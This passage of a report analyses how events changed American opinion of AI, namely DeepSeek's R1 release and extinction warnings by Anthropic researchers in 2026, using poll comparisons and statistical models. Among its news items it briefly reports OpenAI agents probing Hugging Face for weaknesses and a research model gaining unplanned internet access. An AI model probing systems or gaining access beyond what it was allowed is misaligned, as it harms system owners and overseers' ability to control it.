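Interviewing the November respondents again would have been better still. If a fifth of them changed their answer, a panel of 1,500 with the same design effect could have detected an overall change of about four points. Researchers could also have seen whether some people had become more concerned and others less. They would have needed to ask how much each person had heard about the dismissal and what they thought had caused it. People who already feared AI may have been more inclined to believe that safety was the reason, so researchers would have needed the answers from before 17 November to tell whether that belief had raised their concern.

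## The release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged it about as good as OpenAI's comparable model at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of a related model cost less than $6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and chip purchases.

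Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 18% and the company lost $589 billion in market value. The shares rose by about 9% the next day. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States and 51 other countries. Donald Trump, who had returned to the presidency on the day R1 came out, called the release "a wake-up call" for American industry but also "very much a positive development".

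The DeepSeek story had a clearer message than the board crisis did. A Chinese company seemed to have caught up cheaply with the leading American companies. When the story broke, a researcher had already been surveying Americans about AI every day for nine months.

### Fear, rivalry or indifference

The news could have made people more afraid of AI. If a small company could build an advanced model for a few million dollars, many others might do the same, and governments would find them harder to control. There were also worrying reports about the app, which stored users' data in China and avoided sensitive political topics. A security firm found that DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories open to outsiders. Such reports could have turned people against a Chinese app without changing their view of AI in general.

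The news could also have made people want faster development. Issues & Insights' *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) compares R1 to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which caused panic in the United States about falling behind in space. Someone who sees AI as a race may want their country to speed up and still think the technology is dangerous, so fear of AI and support for faster development could rise together.

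Ipsos' *Where Americans stand on AI* argued that people's reactions to advances in AI would probably depend on how these affected their daily lives and whether people like them seemed to benefit. R1's release and the one-day fall in Nvidia's share price changed few people's daily lives, so on this view only those who follow AI closely would have changed their minds.

### Who heard about DeepSeek

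Three weeks after the market fall, 57% of registered voters in the United States had never heard of DeepSeek, 26% had heard of it but knew little about it, and 17% were at least somewhat familiar with it. Only 19% had never heard of ChatGPT. These figures come from the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The poll surveyed 2,076 registered voters between 13 and 15 February.

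These figures place only a loose limit on how much the story could have changed national opinion, because a person can learn that China has caught up in AI and forget which company was involved.

*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) covers a much more attentive audience. It uses posts from seventeen groups on the social network Bluesky, six interested in AI and eleven from academic disciplines, between January 2025 and August 2026. Of the five families of AI models tracked, DeepSeek had the highest weekly peak in posts, at the launch of R1. Posts about DeepSeek then fell to a low level and never reached a similar peak again.

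To separate people who reacted to the news from people who picked up the topic from others, Huynh and colleagues adapted a model of how diseases spread:

rate of joining the discussion = β × (followed accounts now posting about DeepSeek) + μ(t)

Here β measures how easily the topic spreads from one user to another, and μ(t) measures how strongly outside news prompts people to post at time t. The groups that reacted most strongly to the news were not always those in which the topic spread most easily. The researchers counted anyone who had written "deepseek" in the past 24 hours as engaged, whether the post was admiring, fearful or joking, so their results concern attention rather than opinion. No published study appears to have used the release to estimate a change in attitudes.

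### Eleven new respondents a day

The most detailed data on American opinion in these months come from Jones, the sociologist who had worked with Skiena to compare attitudes to human-level AI in 2021 and 2023. Since 18 April 2024, his automated system has recruited 11 new people from Prolific every day and asked how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial ...". He scores the seven possible answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). By 31 May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. Jones pays for the survey himself, at 30 cents per person plus fees, and chose 11 people a day because he could afford that many.

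Average support for AI development was 0.99 in the first 30 days. *Americans' Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) reports an average of 1.16 for the 30 days ending 17 November 2024, but the upward trend was still too weak to distinguish from zero. After a full year and 4,067 respondents, Jones found a statistically reliable rise. *New Study by Dr. Jason Jeffrey Jones Tracks Daily Support for AI* (PR Newswire, 2025) announced this "clear upward trend" on 18 June 2025. Its data ended in April, and by June support had probably been falling for two months. In May 2026, the average was down to 0.46.

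Support thus rose and then fell, and Jones used segmented regression to estimate when it turned. This method fits two straight lines that meet at a date the data determine:

support = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ max(0, t − c) + error

where t is time in years and c is the date of the turn. Before c, support changes by β₁ a year, and afterwards by β₁ + β₂. The computer looks for the value of c that brings the two lines closest to the daily averages. Jones estimated a rise of about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025, followed by a fall of about 0.98 points a year. The standard error of the date is 19 days, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 March to 25 May.

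The market fall of 27 January came 81 days before the estimated turn in support for AI development, a gap of more than four standard errors. If the estimate is right, support kept rising for nearly three months after R1's release. DeepSeek could have caused the turn only after a long delay, and by then even the Bluesky users had largely stopped posting about it.

The date is less certain than its standard error suggests, because opinion may have changed gradually rather than turned sharply. If support followed a smooth quadratic curve, the best-fitting pair of connected lines would always meet at the middle of the data, regardless of when support peaked. The middle of Jones's series is 9 May 2025, about one standard error from his estimate, so his published results also fit a slow change with no particular starting date. More data could settle this, because a sharp turn would stay in April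 2025, while the bend fitted to a smooth curve would move later as the series grew. Jones calls the analysis speculative.

Segmented regression also cannot reveal a sudden jump, because the two lines have to meet. To test for an effect of DeepSeek, a researcher would add a term that equals zero before 27 January and one from that day on:

support = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ max(0, t − c) + δ × (on or after 27 January) + error

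The coefficient δ would measure an immediate, lasting change. A gradual change would appear in the slopes, and modeling a reaction that faded within a week or two would require another term.

### What the daily survey could detect

With 11 people a day, even a large step would be hard to see. Comparing the 30 days before an event with the 30 days after it gives 330 people on each side. The minimum detectable effect in standard deviations is

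2.8 × √(1/330 + 1/330) = 0.22

With only seven days on each side, each group has 77 people and the figure is 0.45. Converting these numbers into points on Jones's scale requires the standard deviation of individual answers, which his published comparison of men and women implies is about 1.65 points.

| Days on each side | People on each side | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | The same in scale points | Change expected from the earlier trend |
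|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 330 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 90 | 990 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

A step of 0.36 points is almost as large as the rise that Jones estimated for the entire first year. It would mean that 36 in every 100 people moved one place up or down the scale within a few weeks. If only the 43% who had heard of DeepSeek reacted, their average would have to change by more than 0.8 points. The daily survey could therefore have detected a very large shift in opinion, but not the moderate effect that a news story might plausibly have.

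A 90-day window improves precision, but the earlier trend alone would produce about half of the smallest detectable change. The result would therefore depend on how well the researcher had estimated that trend. The window would also end on 26 April, after the estimated turn.

Jones's published 30-day averages look more precise than this table allows. He gives the first one a confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.03, or about 0.05 points either way, but with 330 people and a standard deviation of 1.65, the margin should be about 0.18 points. Smoothing the daily figures before averaging them could explain the narrow interval, but the whole series was probably not smoothed, because the interval for his long-term trend is about as wide as unsmoothed daily averages of 11 people would produce. The trend estimates are probably sound, and the 30-day intervals are probably too narrow. Even with the wider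 margins, the fall from 1.16 in autumn 2024 to 0.46 in May 2026 is far too large to be chance.

### A step or a drift?

YouGov's polls suggest instead that Americans were already becoming more negative in the winter. YouGov surveyed about 1,100 adult citizens in each poll. The "before" poll ran from 27 November to 3 December 2024, and the first poll after DeepSeek's release ran from 5 to 7 March 2025. The table gives percentages, with March 2024 results for comparison. YouGov's April results do not include the question about extinction.

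| Answer | March 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | April 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 42 | 34 | 40 | 41 | 47 |
| AI's effects on society will be positive | 27 | 35 | 30 | 36 | 26 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 39 | 36 | 37 | – | 43 |

Between December and early March, the share who expected negative effects rose six points. YouGov's published margins of error imply a design effect of about 1.75, which gives this rise a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points. Someone looking only at these two polls could easily attribute the rise to DeepSeek.

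That is less convincing given the March 2024 poll, in which 42% already expected negative effects (YouGov, 2024), slightly more than in March 2025. The December figure was unusually low, perhaps by chance or because mood had temporarily improved, and a low reading tends to be followed by a higher one whatever happens in between. Even the June 2025 figure of 47% is not significantly higher than the March 2024 figure.

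The 2025 readings also fit a gradual rise better than a sudden jump. A straight line from the December figure to the June one gives 40% in early March and 43% in late April, when YouGov measured 40% and 41%. The share rose by seven points between March and June, which is more than chance would usually produce. If DeepSeek had caused a single lasting jump in January, the March, April and June readings should have been equal apart from sampling error. A jump in January followed by other bad news in the spring would also fit, but four readings are too few to test that explanation.

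These polls are noisy, and the public probably did not change its mind as often as the share who expected positive effects rose and fell. That share fell by five points, rose by six in YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), fell by ten in the June poll, and rose by six to 32% in YouGov's August poll.

Concern about extinction hardly changed between December and March, and a rise of more than about six points is unlikely given the sampling error. Concern rose to 43% in YouGov's late June poll, five months after R1's release. The polls therefore provide little evidence that DeepSeek made Americans more worried about extinction, at least in the first six weeks.

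YouGov's respondents grew more negative about AI between December and March, while support for further development was apparently still rising in Jones's survey. Different samples and sampling error could explain this. People can also expect harm from AI and still support developing it, especially if they worry that China will develop it anyway.

After April, both series became less favorable to AI, and they continued to do so long after the DeepSeek story had ended. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Yet Pew's measure of concern stayed close to 50% from 2024 to 2026. Age may explain part of the difference. Two-thirds of Jones's respondents were under 45 and only 5% were 65 or over, and he found that support fell faster among younger people.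 Pew also found that concern rose among adults under 30, but a fall among people aged 50 to 64 offset the rise.

Nearly 6,000 of Jones's respondents also chose to explain their answers in their own words. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity multiplied by more than six each year, which suggests worry about data centers rather than Chinese competition. The explanations are public, so it would be easy to count references to China or DeepSeek before and after January 2025 to check whether respondents were thinking about the release.

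Jones expected the decline to continue and predicted an average of +0.01 for December 2026, close to the neutral point of the scale. His latest published analysis ends on 31 May 2026, and he planned to continue the survey until at least June 2027.

### A new president on the same day

The most serious confounding event is the change of administration. Trump took office on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and quickly revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Days later, the White House announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and other companies to build data centers. CSET's *Worth Knowing* records that OpenAI released Operator, a program that can use a computer on a person's behalf, on 23 January. Any of these events could have changed what Americans thought about AI.

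The share of Americans who said that the country was heading in the right direction rose from 26% in the Economist/YouGov poll of 19 to 21 January to 37% in the poll of 26 to 28 January. Nvidia's share price fell during the second poll, but the new president is a far better explanation for the rise than DeepSeek. If people who feel better about the country also feel better about its technology, the inauguration could have raised support for AI and hidden a negative effect of DeepSeek.

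Party politics had begun to affect opinion about AI before either event. Up to November 2024, Democrats and Republicans in Jones's survey supported AI development about equally, with averages of 1.13 and 1.02. From December, after the Republican election victory, Republican support was higher. Jones suggests that people may be keener on powerful technologies when their own party controls the government. He also mentions Elon Musk's growing association with AI, which may have put Democrats off. YouGov found that by April 2025, 46% of Republicans expected AI to have positive effects on society, compared with 38% of Democrats and 26% of independents.

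Only about 77 people answered Jones's survey in the week between the inauguration and the market fall, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two events. Comparing their answers with those of the 330 people who took part over the next 30 days could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 points or more. A similar daily survey in another country would have helped more. British respondents, for example, would have seen the same headlines about DeepSeek without a change of government at home, although they too heard a great deal about Trump.

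### The race with China

The prediction that DeepSeek would increase support for faster development remains almost untested, because pollsters asked most of the relevant questions only after the event. From 29 to 31 January, Issues & Insights and the polling firm TIPP asked 1,478 adults about competition with China. They found that 60% were at least somewhat concerned that China might surpass the United States in AI, and that 54% wanted the government to invest more "to stay competitive with China", a phrase that reminds respondents of a reason to say yes. Without an earlier poll, we cannot tell whether the answers would have been different in December.

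ARI's February poll went further, telling respondents that China's latest models were now on par with American ones. In response, 47% chose the answer that this threatened national security, 30% that it could hurt American businesses and jobs, and 23% that they were not concerned. In the same poll, 72% agreed with restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Most of these voters had never heard of DeepSeek, so many of them learned of China's progress from the question itself. The poll is therefore closer to a survey experiment on how people respond to such news than to a measure of the release's effect.

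Americans already thought highly of Chinese technology before R1's release. Pew Research Center's *Chinese company DeepSeek bursts onto the AI scene* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 66% of Americans rated China's technological achievements as above average or the best among wealthy nations, while 56% said the same of their own country. When Pew asked about AI in 2026, 36% considered China more advanced and 12% chose the United States, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a 15-country poll by the consultancy Public First, in which clear majorities in 11 countries believed China was ahead. DeepSeek may have contributed to these views, but Chinese companies released several other strong models in the meantime, and neither poll has earlier results for the same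 question.

Believing that China leads in AI does not make people avoid its products. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded on Apple's and Google's app stores, even though Americans want their country to stay ahead.

Americans' support for regulating AI did not fall after R1's release, as it might have if fear of losing a race had made them less willing to restrain AI. The share who wanted AI to be somewhat or much more regulated was 68% in YouGov's December poll, 71% in March and 73% in April. Allowing for sampling error, a fall of more than about two points between December and March is unlikely. This is only indirect evidence about how fast people want AI to progress, since they can want both stricter rules and faster progress.

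A direct test of R1's effect on public opinion would have repeated a question from Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024). A year before R1's release, 47% of Americans leaned towards slowing AI development and 24% towards speeding it up. ARI found a similar split on government use of AI in February 2025, when 46% wanted agencies to adopt it more slowly and 22% more quickly. But people who want agencies to adopt AI more slowly may still want OpenAI to stay ahead of DeepSeek.

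## The extinction warnings by Anthropic researchers in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in an online post. He wrote that the rush to build a self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives", Chivers reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to build it first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. His post had more than 70 million views by the next evening, according to PBS News Hour. That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk, the Center for AI Safety reported in its September newsletter.

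An online panic followed, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had already given much the same warning. He thought the difference this time was the warning's reach and the political situation. People who had followed the pause letter or the extinction statement already knew the argument. Researchers call such earlier exposure pretreatment, and it limits how far a new warning can move opinion.

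The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that by 16 September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all called for slowing the development of advanced AI, while President Trump had dismissed the talk of extinction. Later polls therefore reflect these responses as well as the warnings.

### Questions asked before and after

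A pollster can measure a change only if it asked the same question before and after 8 September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the figures closest to the subject of the warnings. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in the new results.

The 19-point rise among liberals is not enough to show a strong reaction to Coxon and Hubinger, because the baseline is from 2023. The period since then includes DeepSeek, a change of president and three years of new models. YouGov had published the new figures by 15 September, so it conducted the interviews either before the resignation or in the week after it.

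YouGov (2026) provides a much more recent baseline. Between 31 March and 2 April, it asked 1,099 adult citizens the question about the end of the human race, and 45% were very or somewhat concerned, including 52% of Democrats, 38% of independents and 48% of Republicans. Because the September results are by ideology rather than party, Democrats are only an approximate baseline for liberals.

Quinnipiac University's polls provide the clearest before-and-after comparison. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), published on 30 September, repeated a question about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac presented the results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so it almost certainly conducted the interviews after 8 September. The March baseline comes from a trend table by Quinnipiac University (2026), and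 HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* gives the March sample as 1,397 adults.

The table also includes the Existential Risk Observatory's survey on the causes of human extinction.

| Question | Last reading before 8 September | Next reading | Later interviews after 8 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (published 30 March 2026) | 53% (published 30 September) | Almost certainly |
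| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% of adults, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans (31 March–2 April 2026) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (published by 15 September) | Possibly |
| Existential Risk Observatory: names AI as a possible cause of extinction | 24% (December 2025) | 34% (after the summer of 2026) | Possibly |

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI fell by two points between March and September, while the share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34%. A rise of more than three points in the share expecting more harm is unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −7 to +3 points, if the September sample was about as large as the one in March and weighting added as much noise as it does in YouGov's polls.

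This is the best before-and-after evidence on the September warnings, but the question is a poor match for them. Someone whom Coxon convinced that a superintelligence could kill everyone might still expect AI to make their own daily life easier. The result is strong evidence that the public did not turn against AI in general that month, but much weaker evidence that concern about extinction did not rise.

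Two other YouGov headlines reported rising concern about AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on an Economist/YouGov poll taken from 18 to 21 September, after the resignation, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* was published by 18 September, after a week of warnings. Whether either rise occurred in September depends on when the earlier poll was taken. If it was taken in 2025, the rise includes many months in which opinion was already moving.

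### The rise before September

American opinion of AI had been getting more negative for over a year before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Concern on YouGov's extinction question also fell after 2023 and had recovered by April 2026. The table compares four series, in percent.

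| Measure | 2023 | Late 2024 or 2025 | 2026, before the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46 | 36 | 45 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| Quinnipiac University: more harm than good in daily life | – | 44 | 55 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52 | 50 | 52 |

Comparing only 2023 with September 2026 misses this decline and recovery. Using the low point of late 2024 as the baseline would make the warnings appear to have caused a recovery that had already happened by April.

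The April poll gives a rough idea of how much of the 19-point rise among liberals came before the warnings. If liberals were then as concerned as Democrats, at 52%, ten of the 19 points had already occurred by then. Concern among all adults rose by about 0.2 points a month between June 2025 and April 2026, or by nearly 0.6 points a month if measured from December 2024. At those rates, the national trend would probably have added another one to three points over the five and a half months to September. The warnings could therefore account for about six to eight points.

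Even that remainder may not be real. Liberals are probably more worried than other Democrats, so they were probably already above 52% in April, which leaves less of the difference to explain. The April figure comes from only 362 Democrats, and YouGov's published weights have a standard deviation of 0.809, which implies a design effect of 1.65 (1 + 0.809²). If the later poll included a similar number of liberals, the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference between the two readings runs from about zero to 18 points. The warnings also can't have caused any of the difference if the later poll's interviews took place before 8 September.

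The same reasoning applies to the ten-point rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey. The share naming AI had grown by nine points in the 20 months to December 2025. At that pace, it would have reached 28% by September 2026, six points below the reported figure. With samples of about 300 people, the size the organization used in 2024, a six-point gap is within sampling error.

Extending a trend can also mislead. The share expecting more harm than good in Quinnipiac's polls rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, about one point a month, it would have reached 61% in September, eight points above the actual figure. It is more likely that the rise had already leveled off than that warnings of extinction reassured people. Some of the rise had come from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among those with an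 opinion, 54% expected more harm in April 2025, 62% in March 2026 and 61% in September.

### Polls made for the news

Most of the polls that journalists quoted in September asked new questions. Quinnipiac asked for the first time whether Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and its headline figure was that 73% were very or somewhat concerned. A question that the same poll repeated from March shows no rise in alarm, though a reader who saw only the headline might assume a steep one.

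YouGov's 45% from April is a poor substitute for the missing baseline because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially threaten* survival, which is easier to be concerned about. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", which 18% did, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who gave a definite answer, the figures are 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, so the "not sure" option accounts for about eight points of the 28-point difference between the polls. The wording could account for much of the rest.

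When pollsters write a question in response to an event, they have no baseline, and they take the first reading when attention is highest. If they repeat the question a few months later and the figure has dropped, the drop will look like fading concern, but nobody will know whether opinion has returned to its level before the event or is still above it. The wording also tends to come from the headlines. On 10 September, for instance, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026)). To measure a change, YouGov could have repeated its older British question about the most likely causes of human extinction, on which 17% had chosen AI in 2023.

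These polls are still useful for describing opinion in the weeks after the warnings. The firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune reported that 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The published margin of error, 2.2 points, is what a simple random sample of that size would have, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

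The most extreme answer, "almost certain", is hard to explain as a direct result of the news. Hubinger's estimate was somewhat above 10%, so a person who simply adopted it would presumably have picked "moderate" or "significant". Those who answered "almost certain" may have held that view for years, or may have meant only that the danger certainly exists.

Public First also found that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful. This suspicion limits how far such warnings can persuade. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may find a resigning employee more believable than a chief executive, but neither question distinguishes between them.

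Differences in the wording of polls about a pause can easily be mistaken for a change in opinion. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, and 25% opposed it. Most or all of the interviews must have taken place before the resignation. A week later, Public First found only 48% in favor of a pause, with 31% in favor of continuing.

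The polls don't show that the warnings cut support for a pause by 20 points, because the pollsters asked different questions. Data for Progress described a bill and asked whether people supported or opposed it. Public First made people choose between two positions, and the one against a pause mentioned the significant benefits of advanced AI. Many people choose a middle course when pollsters offer one. Quinnipiac gave four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

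Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The September warnings were mainly about systems escaping human control, so even at the height of the coverage, most people were more concerned about a different danger.

### Liberals and conservatives

Democrats and Republicans in the US used to be about equally worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found them one point apart in June 2025. The table lists the available comparisons in percent. The first column of figures is for Democrats, liberals or 2024 Harris voters, and the second is for Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters.

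| Date | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (by ideology) | 42 | 45 | −3 |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI (by party) | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (by party) | 46 | 37 | 9 |
| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (by party) | 52 | 48 | 4 |
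| By 15 September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (by ideology) | 61 | 44 | 17 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (by 2024 vote) | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious (by party) | 53 | 29 | 24 |

The gap between the parties seems to have opened before September. YouGov found the nine-point difference in the third row six months before the warnings, although its question concerned any technology, not just AI. In April the parties were four points apart on extinction, but 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. The question about effects on society is closer to the one about very serious risks, so it is fairer to compare the 24-point gap of late September with ten points than with four.

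All three September gaps are still wider than April's four-point gap. Some of the difference comes from how the pollsters divided people. Liberals and conservatives usually disagree more than Democrats and Republicans do, because each party has moderate members. It is plausible that the gap really widened in September, but no single question establishes this.

If the warnings contributed to the ideological divide, the president's reaction could explain why. Partisans often take their position on an unfamiliar issue from their leaders, and Trump dismissed the warnings at once. In 2023, when a Democrat was president, concern did not depend on ideology. Yet conservatives did not become less concerned between 2023 and 2026, and nearly all of the divergence came from liberals. Many Trump voters also disagreed with the president, with 60% seeing at least a moderate risk and 44% wanting a pause.

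Conservatives also heard about the resignation, along with Trump's dismissal of it, so they are not an unexposed comparison group. The liberals' extra rise in concern therefore does not measure the effect of the warnings. If the warnings raised conservatives' concern by five points and Trump's response lowered it by five, the polls would show no change among them.

A reaction confined to liberals would also be hard to see in national figures. If liberals are three in ten adults, an eight-point rise among them adds only 2.4 points to the national share. The smallest change that two YouGov polls of 1,100 people each can reliably detect is nearly eight points.

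### Other news in the same weeks

Coxon's resignation was one of at least two alarming stories about AI in September. On 16 September, The Express Tribune also carried a report that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac's reference to "rogue AI agents" fits this story at least as well as it fits the resignation. A respondent who had become afraid of AI by late September could have been reacting to either.

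OpenAI's training pauses are easier to date. On 18 August, before all the later readings, it announced a two-week pause of some training, which may have made people uneasy before Coxon wrote anything. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause came too late to affect the Public First and CBS News polls. It began while the Economist/YouGov poll was in the field, and it could have influenced Quinnipiac's respondents.

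OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September, and people who found such tools useful may have become more favorable to AI, at least in their daily lives. This could have hidden a small negative effect of the warnings on answers to Quinnipiac's question, though few people can have used the agents enough so soon after the launch for it to matter much.

The campaign for the 3 November midterm elections is a more serious problem, because it could have produced the pattern that the warnings are supposed to explain. The bill in the Data for Progress survey came from two progressive lawmakers, and 72% of Democrats supported it, compared with 63% of Republicans. As candidates took sides on AI, liberals may have grown more worried while conservatives' views stayed the same, even without a resignation at Anthropic. British polls avoid this problem, because Britons read the same warnings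 but were not about to vote in the midterms. Answers to the same British poll question in August and late September would be better evidence of the warnings' effect than any of the American comparisons by party.

### Worry, use and votes

Concern about AI has not kept people from using it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share expecting more harm than good rose almost as much. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the British public used AI every week in late October 2026, despite worries about privacy and trust.

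This is weak evidence that people do not mean what they tell pollsters, because someone who gives up a chatbot loses its help without measurably reducing the risk of extinction. Familiarity with AI does not seem to calm people. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults, as MarketingProfs reported. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

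Asking people what they want politicians to work on is a better test of how much a worry matters to them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In the survey, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Overall, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of those two issues.

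By these figures, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with between 5% and 6% of all other voters. Before September, then, people who believed AI would wipe out humanity were barely more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

The warnings could have made voters care more about extinction without changing anyone's beliefs. A voter who already expected extinction in June might have started to care about it in September, after a week of widespread discussion. Repeating the June survey would show whether this happened. Most of the questions pollsters asked in September were about belief and concern, so they would not have measured this change.

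### October and after

After Fukushima, German concern about the environment began to fall about six weeks after the accident. Six weeks after Coxon's resignation is 20 October, so only polls from late October onwards could show whether any effect lasted. Most of the available polls measure opinion at a single point rather than change over time. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC reported in October that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and Britons were still concerned at the end of that month. People were already concerned before September, so neither result shows how much of this concern arose in September and lasted.

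On 5 November, YouGov asked Americans almost the same question about AI's effects on society as in April, when 46% had expected negative effects and 31% positive ones (YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026)). The November poll is a poor test of the September warnings because it came two days after the midterms, and seven months of other news separate it from the April poll.

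People also kept hearing new warnings. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. If concern was still high in November, these stories may have renewed it.

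Researchers do not appear to have published any academic study of the September warnings, panel or otherwise, by early December 2026. Some of the data they would need probably exist. Jones planned to keep his daily survey running through this period, although it could detect only a very large shift. YouGov runs its poll for The Economist nearly every week, and one round ended on 31 August, eight days before the resignation. Any AI question asked in both that round and the 18 to 21 September round would show how answers changed over just three weeks.

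The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) provides the most promising baseline. The center surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, using the same core questions. Unlike most of the September polls, it drew its respondents from a panel recruited by random sampling. A third wave in the autumn would let researchers subtract the change between spring and summer from the change between summer and autumn. For two waves of this size, the minimum detectable effect is about 5.5 points before weighting, so the center could detect a rise like the one Pew found in 2023 but would probably miss a change of two or three points.

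## Survey experiments and events measured on one scale

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose by 19 percentage points. In a randomized study from 2024, five news headlines about such dangers raised readers' answers by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. These changes are in different units, so researchers compare them by converting both to standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers vary. A standardized effect of 0.2 means that the average moved by a fifth of a standard deviation.

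### From percentages to standard deviations

When people answer on a numerical scale, the conversion is a simple division:

standardized effect = difference between the two averages / standard deviation of individual answers

Pollsters usually publish percentages instead. To convert those, imagine that everyone has some level of concern about AI, that these levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and that people call themselves "concerned" if their level is above a fixed threshold. The share who say so then reveals how far the threshold lies from the average, and a change in the share reveals how far the average has moved:

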